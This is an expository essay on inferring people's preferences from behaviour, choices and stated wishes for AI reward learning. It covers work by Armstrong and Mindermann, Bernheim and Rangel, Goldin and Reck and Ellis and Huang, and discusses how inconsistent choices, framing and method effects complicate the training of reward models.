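| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
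| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of the session, so the platform records the same improvement, but one doubles the benefit to the user and the other eliminates it. If p rises any further, the reflective self stops visiting, so engagement rises steadily with p and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the value that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no net benefit.

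The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it assumes that people do what they want. Replacing a greedy company with a well-meaning one would therefore not solve the problem. Content that appeals to impulse may also be more valuable, in which case longer sessions can be a good sign up to a point. Interface choices such as autoplay can likewise be harmless or harmful, depending on the content. To tell these cases apart, a platform needs information beyond session length, such as survey answers.

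Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Many people would agree, but this is the modellers' judgment. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's preferences are the actual ones could accept the same session data and draw the opposite conclusion about what to show that person.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants to take it. The planner is the decision rule that turns the reward function into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function form a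 compatible pair if together they produce exactly what she does. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so collecting more data cannot help.

Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores it and outputs the person's actual behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preference.

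When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any compatible pair reproduces the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than that behaviour. But several absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner contains a full description of what she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake.

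Any sensible pair of planner and reward function can also be negated without changing the behaviour. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner treats each reward as its opposite, the two reversals cancel. The program for the negated pair needs only a few extra symbols.

Suppose Nora takes the bus when it rains and walks when it is dry. She likes staying dry in the rain and walking in good weather, and she always picks the option she likes more. Her anti-rational twin has the opposite tastes and always picks the option she likes less.

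| Weather | What both do | Nora's rewards | Her twin's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take the bus | Bus 1, walk −1 | Bus −1, walk 1 |
| Dry | Walk | Bus −1, walk 1 | Bus 1, walk −1 |

Observing their journeys cannot distinguish Nora from her twin. But an assistant trying to satisfy their preferences should offer Nora a lift when it rains and leave her twin to get wet. Asking them would not help either, because answering is also an action. The twin would choose the answer she least wants to give and say that she likes the bus in the rain.

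Nobody would propose the twin as an account of a real person, but less extreme rival explanations are common. Someone who watches videos until two every morning may enjoy them more than sleep and be choosing well, or she may prefer sleep and be unable to stop. Friends who know her could disagree about which is true, and an assistant would need to know in order to help her.

The claim that absurd pairs are simpler than sensible ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, and that people disagree about this across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair is the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the argument to languages that can briefly express operations such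 as a change of sign. The mirror-image argument needs only that restriction, so simplicity could not tell a sensible pair from its reversal even if every sensible pair were simpler than every absurd one.

### What assumptions about error settle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how people make mistakes, and that observation alone cannot supply those assumptions. They do not conclude that learning from behaviour is hopeless.

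The most common assumption, noisy rationality, is that people choose better options more often, but not always. In its usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. For a choice between two options, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer who treats Bradley–Terry scores as measures of what people want is already making this assumption. The assumption rules out Nora's twin, because an option that someone chooses more often must have the higher reward. It also determines how much higher the reward is, but it treats every error as random. If the woman who stays up watching videos does so every night, noisy rationality implies that she strongly prefers it, and the system becomes more confident of this with each further night.

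Another approach is to include particular biases in the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards that leads people to abandon their own plans. Suppose the woman installs an app in the afternoon to block videos after eleven, then disables it at midnight. A model with this bias can explain both actions by a lasting preference for sleep and a temporary pull towards the videos. The observer still has to decide whether the pull is an error. If she made the afternoon plan out of passing guilt, the midnight choice might better reflect what she prefers.

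Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, deciding whether to match Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. Matching the bet is rational in either case. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she relied on Bob's manner, she probably wants him to win. But an observer who looked inside her head would again have to interpret what they found, to tell which thoughts stood for the cards and which for Bob's confidence.

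All inference needs assumptions, and people infer each other's wants every day with reasonable success. Armstrong and Mindermann take this success as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Those assumptions would settle a great deal, including the direction of most preferences, so a system that used them might do well in ordinary cases. But where people disagree about whether something is a mistake, the same behaviour can lead to different inferred preferences. Behaviour therefore reveals a definite preference only under a given theory of error, which somebody has to choose.

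### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

If behaviour needs so much interpretation, asking people what they want might work better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches for simple decisions about risk. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still on the screen. Finally, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new, similar pairs. Any of these decisions could affect a cash bonus, so subjects had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt.

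Ellis and Huang then gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, either a subject's 13 choices or the subject's prompt, and had it predict the new choices. It was right 74% of the time with the choices, 71% with the prompt, and 65% with no information about the subject. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from expected utility theory, but two choices from easy pairs were not.

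The problem seems to be what people wrote. When Claude wrote the prompts from each subject's 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. These prompts were about six times as long as the subjects' own and mentioned expected value more often. The averages also hide a lot of variation between subjects. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, the prompt did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

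The experiment tested both agents on binary choices between lotteries. One agent had past choices in the same format, while the other had to translate from a prompt. If the format distorts choices, it distorts past and later choices in the same way, which makes the past choices better predictors. If Ellis and Huang had asked subjects to price the new lotteries instead, earlier research on preference reversal suggests that the rankings could have come out differently. The experiment therefore shows that choices predict choices better than these prompts do, but it cannot show that choice is the better target.

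Ellis and Huang also found that the two agents did about equally well for subjects whose early choices never departed from expected utility theory in the pairs designed to detect such departures. Each departure lowered the accuracy of the agent given a prompt by 4.1 points and that of the agent given past choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who depart more often have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But if the departures are mistakes, a prompt could accurately describe what a person wants and still be marked wrong whenever she chooses something else. Recommender systems raise a similar doubt. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies largely abandoned users' ratings because ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. That is a reason to abandon them only if the systems should be trying to predict behaviour.

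Subjects also could not reliably tell which source represented them better. Before making the second set of choices, they decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users choose whether to show or state their preferences therefore doesn't solve the problem. Combining the two sources still leaves open which one to follow when they conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave models both sources, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

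### Gabriel's objections

Some of Gabriel's objections concern measurement. He says that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour without controversial assumptions about rationality, and that behaviour is reliable evidence only about situations people actually meet. Emergencies are rare, but they may be when a system's decisions matter most. A developer could ask people what they would want in an emergency, but that would give up the main advantage of using behaviour. Holt and Laury's results also suggest that people are poor at imagining what they would do when the stakes are high.

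Gabriel's deeper objection is that, even if revealed preferences could be measured perfectly, he sees no clear reason why what someone tends to do should determine what an artificial agent ought to do for her. People harm themselves through ignorance, addiction or impatience, and sometimes on purpose. A defender of revealed preference can answer that the alternative is to let someone else decide what is good for a person. This answer has force when she chose freely among options she understood, but it is much weaker when she went along with a default, because deferring to her behaviour then means deferring to whoever set the default. A developer could also correct for ignorance by asking what she would choose if she were informed, but Gabriel notes that a fully informed person can still want to harm herself.

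People also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. An agent that automatically satisfied such preferences could restrict other people's freedom or help to hurt them. This is a good reason not to act on every preference, but it doesn't show that revealed preference misdescribes what people want. A system could learn that a man wants his neighbour to fail and still refuse to help. The objection applies equally to a target based on what people say.

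The objection that preferences adapt to circumstances is harder to answer. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than those raised in fortunate circumstances. Someone who has never been able to afford a doctor may not look for one, and a system that learned from her behaviour would infer that she cares little about medical care. Asking her might not correct the error, because her stated wishes may have adapted in the same way. One could instead observe what she does once she has more options. But Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour and the setting in which people choose also change preferences, so her later choices might reflect either what she wanted all along or preferences she formed in response to the new options. Someone would still have to decide how many options she needs, and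 for how long, before her behaviour is treated as evidence of her preferences.

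## What a person prefers under every procedure

When a person's choices conflict, an observer who infers preferences from them needs a theory of error to decide which choices to believe. The observer can instead leave the conflict unresolved. If someone chooses one flight over another regardless of which one the website preselects, the observer records that she prefers it. If her choice changes with the preselection, the observer records no ranking. The target then consists only of the rankings that hold under every procedure.

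*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) turned this idea into a general method economists can use to judge whether a policy makes people better off when those people choose inconsistently.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a choice situation, which pairs a set of options with an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may change the choice but is not part of the options, such as the default, the order of a list or the time of the decision. Two flights with the first preselected and the same flights with the second preselected are different choice situations with the same options.

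The observer then specifies a welfare-relevant domain, meaning the choice situations from which to take guidance. Within that domain, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel write this as x P* y. The person need not always choose x, because she may prefer a third option when one is available.

Suppose the least a woman would accept for a bottle of wine is £10 after hearing a low number and £16 after hearing a high one. She unambiguously chooses the wine over any sum below £10, and any sum above £16 over the wine. Between £10 and £16 there is no ranking. The narrower this gap, the closer the result comes to an ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that when the inconsistencies in a person's choices are small, their method gives nearly the same answers as one that ignores them.

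The method makes no claim about what the person wants deep down. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) explains why he and Rangel avoided such claims. A man may split a prize equally with a partner because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might be happier if someone else imposed the unequal split, but none of his choices can show this, since he would also feel guilty about choosing to have it imposed. Because his choices fit several accounts of his well-being, Bernheim and Rangel define the standard by the choices. By that definition, Nora and her anti-rational twin have the same ranking. An assistant that followed this ranking would serve the twin badly, but it could learn Nora's preferences correctly without a theory of error.

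### Why there are no cycles

Bernheim and Rangel give an example of a person whose choices between pairs of options form a circle:

| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| a and b | a |
| b and c | b |
| a and c | c |
| a, b and c | a |

She never takes b when a is available, so a ranks above b. She never takes c when b is available, so b ranks above c. But neither a nor c ranks above the other, because she took c from the pair of a and c, and a from the full set. The relation is therefore not transitive, but it is acyclic, meaning no chain of rankings leads back to its starting point.

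Suppose a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a. Then she could not choose b from the full set, because a is available, or c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. This rules out every option, but she must choose one. The same proof works for a cycle of any length.

The guarantee requires the domain to include a choice from the full set. If the observer sees only the three pairs, all three rankings are unambiguous and form a cycle. A developer whose annotators only compare two responses at a time therefore cannot rely on the guarantee. Asking the annotators to pick the best of three would restore it for those three responses.

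A reward model cannot reproduce these rankings exactly even when they are acyclic. It gives each option a single score, so if a scores above b and b above c, a must also score above c. But the person in the example chose c over a when offered only those two.

If she chooses an option from a set in any situation in the domain, P* ranks nothing else in that set above it. A relation that ranked nothing would also have this property, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks more pairs than any other relation that has it. Ranking x above y where P* does not would mean disregarding an occasion on which she chose y when x was available.

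Because P* takes every choice into account, it can leave simple questions open. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps she doesn't want jam much, or perhaps thirty flavours overwhelm her. P* doesn't rank strawberry jam above or below buying nothing.

### Choosing and pricing the same bets

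The 1990 experiment on preference reversals fits this framework well because its ordinal payoff scheme made choosing and pricing two ancillary conditions for the same two options. If participants had really been selling their bets, the pricing task would have added sums of money to the set of options.

The shares that Tversky and colleagues reported also imply how often the two procedures agreed, with a small discrepancy from rounding:

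| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 30% | 45% |
| Chose the long shot | 4% | 22% |

If a ranking must hold under both procedures, the safe bet ranks higher in about 30% of responses, the long shot ranks higher in 22%, and neither ranks higher in about half. The share with no ranking would probably be smaller for everyday decisions, because the experimenters chose pairs in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. If one bet had both advantages, most people would presumably choose it and price it higher.

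Some of the rankings may be missing because of carelessness, since one careless answer can violate a rule containing the word "never". Someone who picks the better of two replies nine times out of ten has a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row. Asking her again would make an average more precise, but under this rule it makes a ranking more likely to disappear. Bernheim and Rangel's definition takes as given what a person is willing to choose in each situation. Anyone who estimates this from real answers has to decide how many exceptions to treat as errors.

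### When each person answers only once

Applying P* directly requires knowing what the same person would do under each condition. But an employee joins a firm under only one default, and an annotator who rates responses may never compare them. Goldin and Reck criticize Bernheim and Rangel's approach for this reason, and their own method estimates what share of a group prefers an option using only one choice from each person.

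They call any feature that affects choices but not preferences a frame. As with the two pension defaults, anyone who chooses against a frame counts as a consistent chooser, provided that the frame never pushes two people in opposite directions. The method also assumes that people's preferences have no bearing on which frame they face, and that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. Let H be the share choosing the option under the frame that favours it, and L the share choosing it under the other frame. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer the option is:

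L / (L + 1 − H)

The bets can illustrate the calculation, although neither team of researchers applied it to them. More people favoured the safe bet when choosing than when pricing, so H is 74%, the share that chose it, and L is 34%, the share that priced it higher. The formula gives 34 / (34 + 26), so about 57% of consistent responses favour the safe bet. If nothing is known about the inconsistent responses, the share of all responses that favour it could be anywhere from 34% to 74%, the same two shares found by pricing and choosing.

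The 4% of responses that are non-standard reversals conflict with the assumption that the frame pushes everyone the same way. The formula counts these responses twice, once as consistent support for each bet, so it puts the consistent share at 60%. Participants did both tasks, so the consistent responses can also be counted directly, which gives about 52%. The error hardly affects the balance between the bets, since 58% of the consistent responses in the direct count favour the safe one. It affects the bounds more, and correcting it widens them to about 30% and 78%. If each participant had done only one task and the observer dropped the assumption, the bounds would be 8% and 100%.

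People can also give the same wrong answer under every procedure. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who puts too much weight on immediate rewards. She might turn down a pension plan under either default, although joining would make her better off by her own standards. Similarly, if annotators favour longer responses both when they rate and when they compare, both procedures will produce a ranking by length. Adding a third procedure that removes this bias would rule out some of those rankings, but it would not supply the correct ones.

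### What the consistent choosers reveal about the rest

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of an American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. About 49% of new staff were in the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 86% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. By the formula, 63% of employees would have made the same decision under either default, and 78% of those preferred the plan.

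The number of all employees who preferred it depends on assumptions about the others. Every row of the table after the first also depends on the assumption that the default pushed everyone in the same direction.

| Assumption about employees whom the default swayed | Share of all employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|
| None, and the default may push people in opposite directions | 35% to 100% |
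| None | 49% to 86% |
| They are no keener on the plan than the consistent employees | 49% to 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They followed the default because they had little to gain from choosing | 69% |

The data give some support to the third row. In groups where a larger share of employees chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent employees preferred the plan. The highest-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely than the lowest-paid to choose consistently, and among consistent employees, the highest-paid were about 41 points more likely to prefer the plan. The two exact figures rest on assumptions that the enrolment data alone cannot confirm. Of the employees whom the default swayed, 71% prefer the plan under one assumption and 56% under the other.

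Researchers could get better evidence by making some people less susceptible to the frame without changing their preferences, for instance by simplifying a form or allowing more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures about customers deciding whether a company may use their data. At first, 40% consistently agree and 35% consistently refuse. After the change, 45% consistently agree and 50% consistently refuse. The newly consistent customers are 20% of the total, and a quarter of them want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. A developer could run a similar test by giving a random group of annotators more time and checking which responses the newly consistent annotators favour.

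All of this assumes that inconsistent choosers have a preference to estimate. If they form one only when asked, the share of consistent choosers who prefer an option is all there is to estimate, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge. For the bets, only about half of the responses would reflect a ranking.

### Which procedures to admit

Adding a procedure to the domain can remove rankings but never create them, because each ranking must then hold under one more procedure. It may also change nothing. *Online Appendix* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) extends their method to several frames and shows that, if the frames differ only in how strongly they push people towards an option, the two most extreme frames determine the result.

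Excluding a procedure has the opposite effect. An observer who excludes either pricing or choosing from the bets experiment can rank nearly every pair, but only by adopting the answers of the remaining procedure. The safe bet ranks higher in 74% of responses if pricing is excluded and in 34% if choosing is excluded. Excluding nothing doesn't work either, since Bernheim and Rangel concede that people may be so inconsistent across all conceivable situations that their choices offer almost no guidance. Some exclusions are therefore necessary, and each needs a reason other than the ranking it produces.

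The reason for discarding a choice that Bernheim and Rangel defend most firmly is that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. An observer shouldn't infer that they wanted to be hit, and can learn more from what they do when they notice the traffic. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from outside the choice, such as a test of what the person knew or her statement that she had missed something. In annotation, a misunderstanding would justify dropping a comparison by someone who didn't realize that one response continued on a second page. The observer discards her choice without guessing what she would have chosen if she had read it all, so the remaining rankings still come from choices people made.

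Manipulation, which Bernheim and Rangel mention, seems an equally good reason but is harder to identify. A sales pitch can give a customer accurate information and still push her towards the more expensive product. People who agree on every fact about the pitch may still disagree about whether it manipulated her, because that depends on how much persuasion they think is acceptable.

Misunderstanding is not an obvious reason to exclude either procedure in the bets experiment, since participants saw the same probabilities and payoffs in both tasks. Bernheim and Rangel discuss other criteria that might apply. One is coherence, which means keeping a set of situations in which a person's choices fit together. This would seem to favour pricing, because a participant's prices always put the bets in order, whereas her choices can be circular. But any single choice is coherent on its own, so the criterion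 needs a further rule about how narrow the set may be. Another is simplicity, since people may think more clearly about easy decisions. This would favour choosing, because a single choice between two options is about as easy as a decision gets. The two criteria therefore support opposite procedures, and the share of responses favouring the safe bet differs by 40 points between the two procedures.

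Counting how often a person makes each choice doesn't settle what they prefer either. An observer can give one procedure's result a majority by inventing slight variations on that procedure. People may also decide best under a rare condition, for example if they understand the options only when someone presents them in an unusual way.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a person's decision about which of her choices should count is just another choice situation, even if letting her decide might seem fairer than leaving it to an observer. Suppose that on Monday she chooses fruit for Friday's lunch, but on Friday she chooses cake. If she decides in advance which choice should prevail, she does so at a distance from the cake, as on Monday, so her decision cannot show whether distance improves her judgment. Adding that decision to the domain would create a ranking between fruit and cake only if the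 observer also excluded the choice that lost, which assumes that decisions about choices deserve more authority than the choices themselves.

When people disagree about whether to exclude a choice situation, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating it as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes without it. A developer could do this for each pair of options. The preference for a relevant answer over gibberish would probably hold whichever situations were excluded, but the ranking of many pairs of bets would depend on the exclusions.

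### Training on what remains

The obvious objection to unanimity as a learning target is that it leaves too few rankings to train on. Goldin and Reck similarly point out that it yields no information about the people whose behaviour the frame affects. Those are the people for whom the choice of frame matters most. A developer would likewise lose the pairs of responses on which ratings and comparisons conflict, which are likely to include many of the difficult ones.

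A reward model trained without those pairs will still score responses that resemble the discarded ones, using patterns in the pairs that remain. In the bets experiment, the remaining responses favour the safe bet by 58% to 42%, so a model trained on them would tend to favour safe bets in the other cases too. This amounts to assuming that people's preferences are the same where procedures disagree as where they agree. Goldin and Reck's pension data give a reason to doubt this, since the employees swayed by the default were probably less keen on the plan than the rest.

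A system could instead use the unanimous rankings to eliminate every response that another one beats, and leave the choice among the rest to the user or a separate rule. Because P* has no cycles, at least one response in any finite set will remain. This would stop the system from giving an answer when people prefer another available one under every procedure. But in about half of the cases in the bets experiment, both options would remain, and the system would still have to offer one of them first.

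## A common preference estimated from several methods

Requiring unanimity leaves about half of the responses in the 1990 bets experiment without a ranking. A less demanding approach treats each method as a flawed measuring instrument. Two bathroom scales may show different weights for the same woman, but she still has a single weight. Similarly, a person may have a single preference between two options, which her ratings, prices and choices all reflect with some distortion. The target is this hidden preference, which a developer estimates from what the methods have in common. This estimate can rank two options even when the methods disagree.

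### Agreement between unlike methods

Psychologists developed this approach to measure traits such as intelligence and honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. They define reliability as agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible, which they call convergent validity. An annotator who repeats a comparison a week later shows at most that her answers are reliable. If she also rates the two responses separately and the ratings agree with her comparison, that is better evidence that both reflect a preference.

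Two measurements can also agree because they share a method. In 1920, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike argued that a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, was implausibly high for ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality. To separate traits from methods, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren that used ratings by classmates and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy.

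A developer could run the same check by having annotators judge the accuracy and friendliness of responses, once by rating them and once by comparing them. If the accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with the friendliness ratings than with the accuracy comparisons, they are a poor measure of accuracy, however consistent they are.

Someone must decide what counts as the trait before the check can work. Campbell and Fiske point out that this depends on the tester's intent, since one researcher may want to remove a tendency to agree with any statement while another wants to study it. They also reexamined data from a 1936 study that had tried to measure social intelligence separately from general mental alertness, using tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the methods. The correlations did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske swapped the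 traits and methods, the same correlations gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary as traits. Likewise, an annotator's liking for long responses could be a distortion caused by skimming or part of what the annotator wants.

Correlations also miss the disagreement that matters most for preferences. Suppose three people lean towards the safe bet by 1, 2 and 3 points when choosing, and by −3, −2 and −1 points when pricing, where a negative number favours the long shot. The two methods correlate perfectly, yet all three reverse their preference. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* recommends also comparing the methods' averages, which would reveal the four-point gap but not which method caused it.

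### The missing constant

A simple model of the problem splits each answer into three parts:

response = preference + method effect + noise

The response here is how strongly an answer favours the safe bet over the long shot. The method effect is the part of the response that comes from how the question is asked, and repeating the question does not remove it.

Suppose that after many repetitions a woman's answers average 4 when she chooses and −6 when she prices, and that both numbers are on the same scale. Her preference could be any of these:

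| Assumption | Preference | Effect of choosing | Effect of pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing is unbiased | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Pricing is unbiased | −6 | 10 | 0 |
| The two effects cancel | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Both methods favour the long shot | 9 | −5 | −15 |

Every row reproduces her answers exactly. The two effects always differ by 10, and her answers determine only that difference. Adding a constant to the preference and subtracting it from every method effect fits the data equally well. A third method does not help, because it adds one new answer and one new unknown effect.

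Researchers therefore have to fix the constant by assumption. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) explains two ways of doing this, following a distinction by Michael Eid and colleagues. Some methods are interchangeable, such as students picked at random to rate a professor's teaching. Their effects average zero because the trait is defined as the average report across the whole population of possible raters. Other methods are structurally different, such as a person's own report of depression and a parent's report. For these, researchers pick a reference method and measure the others against it. They usually base the choice on a theory about which method is most valid or has the most direct access to the trait. Without such a theory, they typically pick the method most unlike the others.

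*Measuring Method Effects* explains that a method effect is a deviation from a common trait when the methods are interchangeable, but only a difference from another method when they are structurally different.

Choosing, pricing and rating are structurally different. They aren't a random sample of all the ways to ask about a bet, so there is no sampling argument for assuming that their effects cancel. Annotators who fill in the same form are closer to being interchangeable, and averaging over many of them removes individual quirks but not the effect of the form.

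If a developer makes choosing the reference method, the target becomes the preference as measured by choices. The developer can still use prices where choices are missing, after correcting them for the known difference between the methods. But wherever the two methods conflict systematically, the target follows the choices by definition. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a tutorial on a related family of models, notes that the reference method also sets the trait's zero point. This often matters little in personality research, where the question may be which of two people is more anxious. For a preference between two options, zero is where the preference switches from one option to the other, so moving it can reverse the ranking.

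### Weights that change with the task

The contingent weighting model, which Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic introduced in 1988, explains where a method effect might come from. Applied to bets, it gives each one a score:

score = log(probability of winning) + w × log(payoff)

The weight w depends on the method. If people give more weight to dollars when they answer in dollars, w is higher for pricing than for choosing. When w is 1, the score ranks bets by their average payoff, and a lower w gives more importance to the chance of winning.

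The earlier example compared a 28/36 chance of $10 with a 3/36 chance of $100. The natural logarithm of the probability is 2.23 higher for the safe bet, and that of the payoff is 2.30 higher for the long shot. The scores are equal when w is 2.23/2.30, or about 0.97. The safe bet ranks higher when w is below that value, and the long shot ranks higher when w is above it.

Suppose the weight is 0.8 when someone chooses and 1.2 when she prices. These numbers are invented, but they produce the standard reversal. A researcher who assumes that the method effects cancel would average the weights, and the result depends on which methods are in the average:

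| Methods | Average weight | Higher-ranked bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing (0.8) and pricing (1.2) | 1.0 | Long shot |
| The same plus a third method (0.7) | 0.9 | Safe bet |
| The same plus a fourth method (1.3) | 1.0 | Long shot |

The woman's answers to the first two questions stay the same throughout. Her estimated preference changes because the researcher added methods.

The choice of methods affects a pair's ranking only when the weight at which its ranking reverses lies between the methods' lowest and highest weights. If the long shot paid $1,000, it would rank higher at any weight above 0.49, which includes all four methods. If it paid $40, the safe bet would rank higher at any weight below 1.61, which also includes all four. The pairs that do depend on the choice of methods are exactly those that unanimity leaves unranked. Assuming only that the true weight lies between the lowest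 and the highest gives the unanimous rankings and no others. Ranking the remaining pairs requires the stronger assumption that the true weight is at a particular point in that range.

Assuming the true weight is 1 would make the target the average payoff, but a person who prefers a good chance of $10 to a small chance of $100 is not making a mistake. Testing each method on questions with an obvious answer doesn't identify the true weight either, because when one bet has both the better chance and the larger prize, every positive weight ranks it first. Only pairs where people must trade one advantage against the other can distinguish the weights, and those pairs have no known correct answer.

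Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky found evidence that weights do shift with the task. As in the road-safety study, people filled in a missing number to make two options equally attractive, in this case two bets. Someone who says a $100 long shot would have to pay more than $100 to match the high-probability bet must prefer the high-probability bet to the original long shot. The answers favoured the high-probability bet 73% of the time when people filled in a probability, but 49% when they filled in a payoff. Both tasks are versions of matching, so a researcher who wants to average over methods has to decide whether to count them as one method or two.

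The model also cannot produce circular choices within one method, because each method gives every option a single score. Li and Loomes found that people make such choices about delayed payments.

### When most methods agree

A majority vote seems to need fewer assumptions than an average. In their study of delayed payments, Tversky and colleagues compared people's choices with ratings of attractiveness and with prices. Ratings contradicted choices in 11% of cases, while prices contradicted them in more than half. Because choices and ratings mostly agreed, a majority vote would suggest that pricing is wrong.

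Agreement among a majority of methods is stronger evidence when the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three methods ranks a pair correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is correct 78% of the time. If two of them always make the same errors, those two always determine the majority, which is then correct only 70% of the time, the same as one method alone.

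If answering in dollars distorts prices, ratings and choices should agree with each other whether or not they are right, since neither is answered in dollars. Adding a second method with answers in money might well turn their two-to-one majority over prices into a tie. Li and Loomes also found more ordinary rates of return in direct valuations, which is some reason to side with prices.

According to *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, the methods should ideally be "differently flawed". Agreement is most informative when their known distortions are in opposite directions. For example, pricing draws most people towards the long shot. If someone still prices the safe bet higher, and also chooses it, that ranking has better support than two similar questions could give it. But in this example the methods again agree, and when methods with opposite distortions conflict, counting them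 does not show which one is closer to the truth.

### Combining feedback in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have a practical reason to combine methods, because people reveal what they want in many ways and each gives only limited information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general scheme. They interpret each piece of feedback as a choice that approximately maximizes a hidden reward function, which assigns a number to every possible course of a robot's behaviour. For each type of feedback, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then proportional to:

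exp(β × reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

This is the assumption of noisy rationality again, with β describing how reliably she picks better options.

The scheme also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Suppose a woman switches off a robot that is rolling towards a vase, when she could have done nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path it was about to take. The robot can infer that she probably assigns more reward to the first path. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions in the same way. All are evidence about one reward function, so the robot can update a single set of beliefs after each.

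The designer has to supply the options and the grounding, and either can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, as in a demonstration, the designer may misjudge what the person was choosing from. They assume that a person who gives a punishment signal preferred the behaviour she had expected to the behaviour she saw. But if she expected very little, she may reward a mediocre performance.

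Recent research still assumes a single reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. It represents a rating by the behaviour the person rated, regardless of the number she gave, so it needs a further constraint to interpret the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise uses one set of reward weights to explain demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to switch the robot off.

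The scheme allows for noise, but it has no separate term for the effect of the method. A designer who knows about a distortion could write it into the grounding function. Otherwise, any positive β makes the option with more reward the more likely answer under every method. The scheme then cannot reproduce the result of the 1990 experiment, in which choices tended to favor one bet and prices the other.

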